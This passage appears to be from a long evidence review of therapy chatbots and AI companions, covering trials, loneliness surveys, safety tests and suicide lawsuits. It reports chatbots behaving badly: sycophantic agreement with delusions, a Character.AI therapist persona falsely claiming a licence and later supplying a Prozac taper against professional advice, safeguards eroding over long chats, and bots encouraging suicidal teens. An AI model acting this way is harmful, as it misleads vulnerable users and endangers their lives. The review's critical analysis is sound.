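Even the difference between the groups may overstate what the chatbot's therapy did. Let B be the improvement that would have happened anyway, A the benefit of receiving attention and expecting to improve, and C the benefit of the therapy itself. Let W be any improvement that people lose because they are waiting, for example because they put off looking for a therapist. Then

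fall with the chatbot = B + A + C

fall on the waitlist = B − W

difference = A + C + W

The difference in the Therabot trial was 3.7 points after eight weeks. If A and W were each 1 point, the therapy would account for 1.7 points. Nobody knows the values of A and W, but A is probably above zero because participants knew which group they were in and the app contacted its users daily. However, the researchers did try to give both groups similar amounts of contact.

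Whether patients would notice a 3.7-point difference is also debatable. The Mental Elf cites 5 points as a meaningful fall on this scale, while other researchers use about 3.3.

In a Swedish trial of two therapy chatbots, neither was significantly better than a waitlist at the end of treatment. Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026), in *Anna vs. Judith*, assigned 102 adults with social anxiety disorder to one of the chatbots or the waitlist for four weeks. Simon delivered CBT, and Samuel delivered psychodynamic therapy, which looks for hidden feelings and repeated patterns in relationships. Anxiety fell substantially with Samuel (d = 0.79) and Simon (0.72), but it also fell on the waitlist (0.54).

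A month later, Samuel's users were significantly less anxious than the waitlist group (d = 0.65). Simon's result was similar (0.51) but not statistically significant. The benefit may have taken time to appear, or dropout may have distorted the result. By then, 14 of Samuel's 34 users and 11 of Simon's had no anxiety score, compared with 3 of the 34 people on the waitlist. If people who were doing badly were more likely to leave, the chatbots would look more effective than they were.

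### Comparisons with ChatGPT and a workbook

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, *JMIR Mental Health*, 2026) reports a trial comparing ChatMind, a chatbot built for therapy, with ChatGPT. ChatMind delivers solution-focused therapy, which helps people set a goal and find a small step towards it. Over three weeks, 44 people were supposed to have nine sessions with ChatMind, and 60 were supposed to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, treating it as a therapy chatbot. Another 43 received neither until the study ended.

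Depression scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind (d = 0.47) and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44) than in the control group. Neither difference reached the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues treat as clinically important. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or daily functioning.

The two chatbots' effects on depression differed by 0.03 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. The trial was therefore too small to show that they work equally well. More than a third of the participants did not complete the final survey. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. ChatMind's more therapy-like structure may have put some people off, but ChatMind also took more steps to access.

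In a larger trial, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) recruited 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Everyone received the same CBT lessons and exercises for six weeks. One group worked through them in conversation with a chatbot, which also offered emotional support and guided sessions. The other group had a static digital workbook. The research team included staff of Limbic, which makes the chatbot.

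People spent an average of 61 minutes with the chatbot and 16 with the workbook. Yet depression scores fell by 2.7 points in both groups, and anxiety scores fell by 2.5 points with the chatbot and 3.1 with the workbook. The rates of improvement did not differ significantly, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that the two were equivalent.

So a conversational character kept people's attention for longer without making them any better on average. But an hour over six weeks is a small dose, and Therabot's users spent about six times as long. People who chose more guided sessions with Limbic's chatbot had larger falls in anxiety, while those who chatted more freely did not. Because people chose their own activities, the sessions may not have caused the difference.

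Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers, even after a full year. Shroff (2026) also reports no benefit around the time of birth in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*. But people given access to a chatbot may not use it, and one made for general health questions may not provide therapy.

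### What the reviews add

A 2026 systematic review in *Clinical Psychology Review*, by Jaroszewski, Jonathan and colleagues, covers randomised trials of generative AI in people who had clinically significant symptoms at the start. This focus is useful because trials such as Kuta and colleagues' recruited from the general public, where many people have little room to improve. The review describes the trials rather than averaging their results, which suits a field where the chatbots, conditions and control groups differ so much.

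*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a comprehensive review in which generative AI modestly reduced depressive symptoms, but the trials were too weak to show whether the technology itself was responsible.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* averages the results of ten studies with 1,301 participants, in which CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.17 to 0.62). In eight studies of anxiety, the average effect was almost zero, at 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15). Therabot's large effect on anxiety therefore looks unusual, and another team should try to reproduce it.

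Many of the older trials are also poor evidence about the chatbots people use now. Of 16 trials in *Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms*, only one used generative AI, and all 16 relied at least partly on fixed rules. The safety record of chatbots that rely on fixed rules may not apply to chatbots that generate their own replies.

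### Harms depend on how researchers ask

Kuta and colleagues received no reports of adverse events. In the Limbic trial, 37% of chatbot users and 38% of workbook users reported at least one. In the Swedish trial, 76% of the 45 people who answered a questionnaire on negative effects reported at least one.

These figures differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions. McFadyen and colleagues asked every week about any new health problem, so their count included injuries and infections. Only one of the 190 events in the chatbot group involved a complaint about the app, and none was serious. Hlynsson and colleagues instead asked about a list of possible negative effects of therapy. Of those who answered, 47% said the treatment had brought back unpleasant memories, and 29% said it had increased unpleasant feelings. Both can happen when therapy is working, so they don't necessarily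 mean the chatbot did anything wrong.

The Swedish researchers also encrypted the conversations to protect privacy, so they could not read them. Participants could flag inappropriate replies, and nobody did, but someone who is being misled or flattered may not realise there is anything to flag. In the Therabot trial, staff read all the replies and found some that needed correcting.

The trials also left out many of the people at greatest risk. The Limbic trial excluded anyone who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, and the Swedish trial excluded people at substantial risk of suicide. These precautions are sensible in an experiment, but an app that anyone can download has no such screening.

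Only 18% of studies on generative AI for mental health had a safety protocol for detecting risk, and 16% had one for harmful content, according to *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support*. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), an August 2026 review catalogued 22 types of harm from chatbots, but it remains unclear how often errors, bias and sycophancy occur.

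### Stigma and inappropriate replies

Safety tests can include situations that would be unethical to create in a clinical trial. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and other models respond as a good therapist should. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions. They also responded inappropriately to some common and critical problems, for example by encouraging delusional thinking, which the researchers attribute partly to sycophancy.

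Larger and newer models had the same problems, so Moore and colleagues doubt that existing safety methods will solve them. They also argue that a therapeutic alliance requires human characteristics, including an identity and something at stake. By that standard, the ratings for Therabot, Samuel and Simon measure how the relationship feels to the client, not whether a real alliance exists.

The results of the test and the trials are compatible, because a chatbot can help most users with ordinary low mood and still fail someone with delusions. An average symptom score would barely reflect that failure. Today's models are several generations newer than those in the test. Some kept their boundaries in Singh and colleagues' simulated conversations, but those conversations did not test for stigma or responses to delusions, so they are not evidence that newer models have overcome these faults.

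### Therapist characters with false credentials

*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report from two US consumer groups, tested four popular therapist characters and one psychiatrist character on Character.AI. One researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked their psychiatrist and their antidepressant, Prozac. Each character had a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages.

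One character falsely claimed to be licensed, and its public profile also described a licensed therapist. The psychiatrist character's profile promised diagnosis and treatment. All five characters said the conversation was confidential, although Character.AI's terms let the company distribute and commercialise what users write.

Character.AI displayed a warning that the character was not a licensed professional, but it disappeared once the conversation began. A second warning, to treat everything as fiction, stayed on the screen. Users might reasonably have been unsure whether it applied to the promise of confidentiality.

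The characters initially urged caution about stopping Prozac, but two of them later supplied a plan for coming off it. The most popular therapist character's replies changed as follows:

| Approximate message | What the user raised | How the character replied |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Perhaps stopping the medication | Asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew |
| 63 | Wanting to stop | Praised the user's bravery |
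| 68 | Whether stopping was a good idea | Recommended a slow reduction with a doctor's guidance |
| 97 | How to reduce the dose | Gave a schedule of reductions |
| 115 | The psychiatrist's view that the drug was good for them | "Forget the professional advice for a moment" |

The decline was uneven. The chatbot became cautious again at message 68, when the user asked for an opinion instead of announcing a wish. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's replies depend heavily on the latest message. By message 97, however, the chatbot no longer advised seeing a doctor when the user directly asked for a schedule.

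The test cannot separate the effect of a long conversation from that of a persistent user, because the researcher kept complaining about the medication and did not ask for a schedule in a fresh conversation. The results show that a character can give warnings early on and unsafe advice later, but they can't show how often this happens, because there was only one tester and one conversation per character.

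The characters kept their voices much better than they kept to their limits. After about 150 messages, the psychiatrist character offered to help the user stop Prozac while still describing its gestures and gentle tone. The false credentials also fit the persona, since a character whose profile describes a licensed therapist stays in character by claiming a licence. Making these characters more stable would therefore preserve the false claim unless somebody also rewrote their profiles.

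### Did any trial test the persona?

None of these trials measured whether a chatbot's voice, traits and limits stayed the same. The Swedish trial came closest by measuring alliance every week. Between the first and fourth weeks, average ratings on a scale from 0 to 30 rose from about 22 to 25 for Samuel and to 24 for Simon. But these ratings measure a relationship, and they could rise even if the chatbot became more flattering or strayed from its method.

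Some participants' complaints in that trial suggest that continuity matters. They found it disruptive when the chatbot forgot what they had discussed or repeated an exercise. Others wanted it to limit their use, because it kept replying for as long as they wrote. So better memory and a way to end sessions may matter more for a therapy chatbot than a more distinctive personality.

The trials also did not vary the persona while keeping the therapy constant. Hlynsson and colleagues used the same underlying model to deliver two different therapies. ChatMind and ChatGPT differed in both persona and method. The Limbic trial kept the CBT lessons the same but compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so it did not test which persona works best.

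*LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* mentions an experiment that varied a therapy chatbot's identity, behaviour and personality. The experiment used five-minute sessions to test which versions people preferred, not which improved their health. Kirk and colleagues varied their chatbot's warmth and measured health, but the chatbot was not delivering a treatment.

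In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) used simulated users and clinical experts to examine how well a GPT-4o chatbot delivered a structured treatment. A trial could add this kind of check to its symptom questionnaires. It could give all participants the same course of CBT from the same character, but regularly remind the chatbot to stay in character for only half of them. Researchers would then score the character's voice, method and limits separately, because a chatbot that sounds the same every week may still have stopped disagreeing with its client.

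## How companion users fare over weeks, months and a year

Many people who talk to companions like Nora are not patients, and studies of them mostly measure loneliness, time with other people and general well-being. People often feel less lonely just after talking to a caring chatbot. In most trials lasting a few weeks, however, companions have little or no average benefit. In surveys lasting a year, people who use companions heavily report slightly lower well-being, but we can't tell from those surveys whether companions cause the difference, because users chose how much to chat.

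### Relief after one conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had online workers spend 15 minutes on a randomly assigned activity. Some talked to Jessie, an upbeat chatbot that ran on GPT-3, while others talked to another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. All rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
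|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, after a conversation with either the chatbot Jessie or a person. The fall with YouTube was not statistically significant. The person was a stranger from the same website, so the result doesn't show that Jessie was as good as a friend. The groups were also small. Participants answered the same loneliness questions twice within a short time, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

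In a later experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues used GPT-4 for every chatbot and changed only the persona. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant that avoided emotional replies. It did not change significantly with a chatbot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, compared with 25 with the assistant. The persona must account for these differences, but the researchers deliberately made the assistant cold, so the gap between a companion app and an ordinary general assistant is probably smaller.

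The relief did not seem to build up over a week, and most of it had probably gone by the next day. In a week-long experiment, 314 people talked to the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported their loneliness. Each chat reduced loneliness by an average of 5.9 points, leaving the chatbot users about 5 points less lonely than the comparison group. But before each day's chat, their loneliness averaged 36.6 points. The comparison group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth.

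More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the comparison group (14%), though the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts. In the published version of the paper, De Freitas and colleagues make the suitably limited claim that companions can reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness" (quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review).

### Trials lasting two to six weeks

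*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a University of British Columbia (UBC) trial that tested whether two weeks of daily chats would make people less lonely in general. The researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a single sentence in a journal.

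UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Talking to Sam, the chatbot, eased loneliness no more than writing in a journal. But students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling, which fits the short-term relief in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments.

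Sam's messages expressed more empathy than those from the human partners, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. The researchers suspect that people feel less lonely partly because they can support someone else. A fellow student can also become a friend, and a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details.

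The comparison may have favoured the human partners, because each pair met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Most of the students also weren't very lonely at the start, which left little room for Sam to help. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggests that companions could be more valuable for isolated people, such as some older adults. Unlike a student, a housebound person may have nobody to text except a chatbot.

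In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to talk to Replika, a commercial companion, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks; 155 completed the study. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure that includes a sense of belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

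Replika had one measurable effect. After one week and again after two, its users were more likely than the word-game players to say they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. The difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Wanting company could lead someone to call a friend, or it could mean that Replika had left a need unmet, and the results don't show which.

Users' own impressions were more positive than their questionnaire scores. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. But they did not score significantly better on the separate, broader social health scale.

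The largest of these trials came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In the latest version of the paper, none of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they were assigned.

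An earlier version, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time. That comparison can mislead because the voices led people to talk longer. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 minutes with the expressive voice. Suppose only quite lonely people text for six minutes, while the expressive voice leads almost anyone to talk that long. Among people who chatted for six minutes, the voice users would be less lonely even if the voice had no effect on loneliness.

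Everyone in Fang and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so it also provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

At least one longer experiment, a six-week study cited by De Freitas, found that college students who received a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not. Part of that benefit may have come from students expecting the app to help, as may also be true in the therapy trials that used a waitlist. The app was also designed to improve well-being, so it may help more than a companion designed for entertainment. By contrast, Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial found no measurable health advantage for warm chatbots over cold ones.

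### Surveys and forum posts over a year

Evidence about longer use comes mostly from people who had already chosen a companion. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a single survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but slightly more than half described the chatbots with terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". More than 80% of the chat sessions that 244 users donated were mainly about emotional and social support.

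More intense use initially seemed to go with higher well-being. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, it went with lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbots mainly for companionship. People who shared more sensitive information with the chatbots also tended to have lower well-being, whereas disclosure between people usually goes with higher well-being. A single survey can't show whether the chatbot use or the low well-being came first, and someone already in serious trouble has more to disclose and more reason to want company.

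*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. The first survey had 1,182 respondents, and the second reached 439 of them, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. Heavier users at the start were more likely to still be using chatbots a year later. Heavier users also tended to use chatbots more for companionship and tell them more about themselves. Among the 331 people who continued, the share who described their relationship with the chatbots as at least partly companionship rose from 52% to 66%.

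People who were still heavily engaged with chatbots at the second survey had lower well-being than expected from their first survey, but the effect was tiny. For someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average, continued heavy use accounted for a drop in well-being of about 0.03 standard deviations. Initial use had no significant direct link to later well-being.

The researchers also had no information about any changes Character.AI may have made to its models or rules during the year, so they could not test whether users fared better when their characters stayed the same.

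Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed a broader group of more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries every four months for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that at each survey, 26% to 30% had recently used chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation or advice about life decisions.

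People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and increased use predicted greater isolation at the following survey. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but more use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Dunn explains the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* by noting that people's general sense of connection is stable, so a technology is unlikely to change it quickly. The measure of isolation was also a single question, which is less dependable than a full scale. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns rather than testing a prediction fixed in advance.

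An Aalto University study compared the language in nearly 2,000 Reddit users' public posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned using Replika. It also compared these users with similar people. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts focused increasingly on relationships and contained more signs of loneliness and depression than the comparison groups' posts. But someone may start using Replika because their marriage is failing, and the marriage could be causing the distress in their later posts. Matching people on their earlier posts can't fully rule this out.

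### Who takes part and who drops out

Losing participants can create an apparent change even if nobody's life has changed. Suppose a survey starts with 500 contented users who rate their well-being at 6 out of 7 and 500 unhappy users who rate it at 4, for an average of 5. A year later, everyone feels the same, but only 30% of the contented users and 50% of the unhappy users return. The new average is

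(150 × 6 + 250 × 4) / 400 = 4.75

The app would seem to have made people less happy, when contented users had simply been less likely to answer.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, happier people and heavier chatbot users were indeed less likely to return for the follow-up. The odds of returning were about 27% lower for people whose starting well-being was one standard deviation higher, and about 37% lower for those whose chatbot use was one standard deviation heavier. The researchers accounted for each person's starting well-being, which avoids the simple error in the example. They also estimated how likely each participant was to return and adjusted the results for this, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

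Nearly all of the missing people had become inactive on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them, so they had not refused the second survey for reasons related to Character.AI. But the study would understate the harm if some heavy users left Prolific because their lives were getting much worse, and overstate it if others left because they had found better jobs and were doing well.

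Self-selection can also make companions look better than they are. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), 82% of companion users described only positive effects, compared with 25% of people who had never used one and were imagining the effects. People who found companions useless or upsetting had probably stopped using them, so a survey of current users would mostly miss those people.

Random assignment removes this problem when researchers compare groups, but it doesn't make the participants typical companion users. About 72% of the people in Fang and colleagues' trial had never used a companion chatbot, and they were completing a daily task rather than talking to a character they had chosen. The results may not apply well to Carla, who sought out Nora and has talked to her for two years.

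### Does chatbot time replace time with people?

Social displacement means that time with a chatbot takes the place of time with other people. Zhang and colleagues found some support for it. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensely spent somewhat less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through time with people:

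−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact with people, and about 0.06 lower through the remaining link. On these figures, reduced contact explains only about a quarter to a third of the total. The paper concludes that it is the main explanation because the remaining link was no longer statistically significant, but a link can miss significance because the estimate is too uncertain, even when the link isn't zero.

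The order of events is also unclear. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they could not check whether it fell as chatbot use rose. Someone who moves to a new city, for example, may lose touch with friends first and then start talking to a chatbot.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, published November 2026) tested displacement by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent on other devices.

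Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact and social support, but no significant improvement in mood or general well-being. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely by 0.16 standard deviations.

These results are weak evidence about companions or personas, because about 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Carla might just miss Nora if she gave her up for two weeks, or she might see her friends more.

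The trial suggests that a chatbot can displace human contact even when users don't become attached to it. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking AI, and small requests like these can start a conversation. But the people who used AI most each day did not gain most from stopping, as they should have if AI simply took up time that people would otherwise spend together. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer did gain more, perhaps because it had become a bigger part of their routines.

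The trial has other weaknesses. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out people who depended on it heavily. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have made a special effort to socialise. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. About a fifth of the two-week participants who finished had used AI at some point when they were supposed to avoid it.

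### Do lonelier people use companions more?

Heavy use and loneliness may be linked partly because loneliness leads people to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn's surveys support this on both of their measures, since isolated or disconnected people later used chatbots more. People in the Aalto study also told interviewers that they had turned to companions when they were lonely, grieving or going through a relationship breakdown. Folk and Dunn did not find that major life events, including break-ups, led to more chatbot use, so feeling isolated may matter more than any particular event.

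Fang and colleagues' trial gives another reason to suspect that loneliness drives use. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to how participants fared, but the amount of time they chose to spend with the chatbot did predict it. One would expect this if people who were already struggling used the chatbot more.

It does not rule out harm from heavy use, however, because the assigned conditions changed average use by less than two minutes a day. Even if an extra hour a day made people lonelier, a two-minute difference would probably be too small to show it. A stronger test would randomly assign some heavy companion users to a time limit and follow the whole group for several months.

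Both directions could also operate at once, as Folk and Dunn's results on emotional isolation suggest. In a simple model, let L be a person's loneliness and U their chatbot use, both measured in standard deviations from their usual level. Four months later,

new L = 0.6 × L + 0.1 × U

new U = 0.6 × U + 0.1 × L

As an example with invented numbers, suppose something makes a person one standard deviation lonelier than usual while their chatbot use is normal. After four months, their loneliness is 0.6 standard deviations above usual and their chatbot use is 0.1 above. Their loneliness falls to 0.37 after eight months and 0.23 after a year, compared with 0.36 and 0.22 if the chatbot had no effect. Loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other, but the person still recovers almost as quickly as they would have without the chatbot.

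If these effects were stronger, they could create the vicious circle that Zhang's team warns about, in which lonely people turn to companions and then see less of other people. Existing studies do not show that this is common. Folk and Dunn found that average social use of chatbots stayed about the same over the year, which does not suggest that most users kept increasing their use.

### Why the same companion may help one person and not another

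An average effect near zero could mean that companions do almost nothing for anyone, or that some people benefit while others get worse. The survey of Character.AI users suggests that effects differ between people, because intense use was associated with lower well-being mainly among those with few human relationships. People who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful tended to have good well-being scores.

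*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI. It argues that the same system intensifies a user's existing emotional state, so the outcome can be good, neutral or bad. A companion that warmly agrees with whatever the user says could do this. If Ana comes home excited about a party, Nora's enthusiasm may encourage her to go to the next one. If Dev comes home convinced that everyone dislikes him, Nora's sympathy may make him more certain of it. But 30 interviews can't show how often this happens, and people may describe their past feelings differently once they know how the relationship turned out.

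A person can also feel close to a companion and remain lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it mainly as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. The closer groups felt much more cared for and connected in the AI relationship, but closeness was only weakly related to general loneliness. Carla could feel cared for by Nora and still wish she had someone to eat dinner with. This may be why users praise companions in interviews while trials find no change on loneliness scales.

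The groups also did not follow the usual division between practical and emotional use. People with close bonds often valued their AI for its usefulness too, and they did not necessarily believe it had a mind. Asking users whether they think a companion is conscious would therefore be a poor way to find the most attached users. Sahandi and Banks also cite earlier research that sorted users of companion chatbots into seven groups, including "Fulfilled Dependent" and "Socially Challenged Frequent" users, so frequent or dependent use does not always go with the same degree of satisfaction.

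How people use a chatbot may matter as much as how lonely they are. In another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the others talked to AI about something unrelated. Those who rehearsed were more likely to have the real conversation. The chatbot's supportive manner did not make them more disappointed when the other person responded differently. Some Replika users in the Aalto study also practised hard conversations, such as one with a work supervisor.

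Here the chatbot leads to human contact instead of replacing it. If Dev wants to apologise to a friend, Nora could help him find an opening sentence and then encourage him to call, all while keeping the same voice and history. But this helps only if he has a friend to call, and severely lonely people may not. Dunn says researchers still don't know whether chatbots help or harm them. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but are a poor replacement for a meal.

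## Suicide risk, delusions, minors and the law

Average scores for loneliness or well-being reveal little about the few users who are suicidal or losing touch with reality. For them, one bad reply may matter more than a year of pleasant conversations. Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits, in which each side selects what it quotes, and from figures that companies publish about their own products. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). Lawmakers have moved faster, and several now regulate what a companion must do in a crisis.

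### How a persona fails in a crisis

Suppose Dev writes to Nora late one night, "I'm coming to join you in the lighthouse. Nobody will miss me here." Within the story, this is a sad, romantic line, and a reply in character would welcome him. But it may also mean that Dev is thinking of suicide in real life. A prompt that tells the model never to leave its role favours the first reading. A sound reply would ask him directly what he means.

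Nora could also fail by staying in character even after Dev's meaning is clear, as the melancholy poet did when a user wrote about wanting to die.

A companion can also do harm by agreeing with a user's delusions. If a user writes that his neighbours are reading his thoughts, a sympathetic companion may treat the belief as true by asking how long they have been doing it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The company wrote that ChatGPT might take this as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

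Limits can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. The therapist character similarly urged caution about stopping Prozac at first, but later supplied a schedule for stopping it.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had spent months talking to Character.AI characters, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, he told the character in their last exchange that he could come home right away, and it encouraged him to. If so, the model may have been continuing a romantic role-play while he was talking about his death.

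Garcia sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet in October 2024, alleging that a defective product had caused her son's death. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim and that the app was not legally a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim and removed Alphabet from the case, but let the rest proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

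Under that distinction, a missing age check is clearly part of the app, but a character's loving reply could count as a design defect, an expression or both. No court will decide that question in this case, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and Garcia dismissed the suit on 15 October, three days after Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy. The court record does not include the settlement terms. Moen reports that three other families' suits against the company also ended in settlements that month. Neither the settlement nor Conway's ruling, which decided only that Garcia's claims could go forward, establishes what caused Sewell's death.

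### Adam Raine and the ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had used ChatGPT, not a companion app, first for homework and then to talk about his mental health. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and, after an earlier attempt, helped him hide the signs.

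Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. OpenAI argued in court that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

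Both sides' counts could be accurate. A message that recommends a crisis line also mentions suicide, so the figure of 1,275 doesn't show how often the chatbot encouraged it. Nor do 100 good referrals make up for a harmful reply on another night. A court would need to read the replies in order and hear evidence about the rest of Adam's life.

The death of Zane Shamblin in 2025 is the clearest example of how a steady persona can be dangerous. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes his chats with ChatGPT from about four in the morning on the day he died. When he indicated that it was time to end his life, ChatGPT called him "brother" and told him to rest easy. It sounded like a loyal friend throughout, but a loyal friend would have tried to stop him and get help.

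Even a kind and sensible reply from a chatbot can leave a suicidal user in danger if they have told no one else, because the reply doesn't alert anyone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend.

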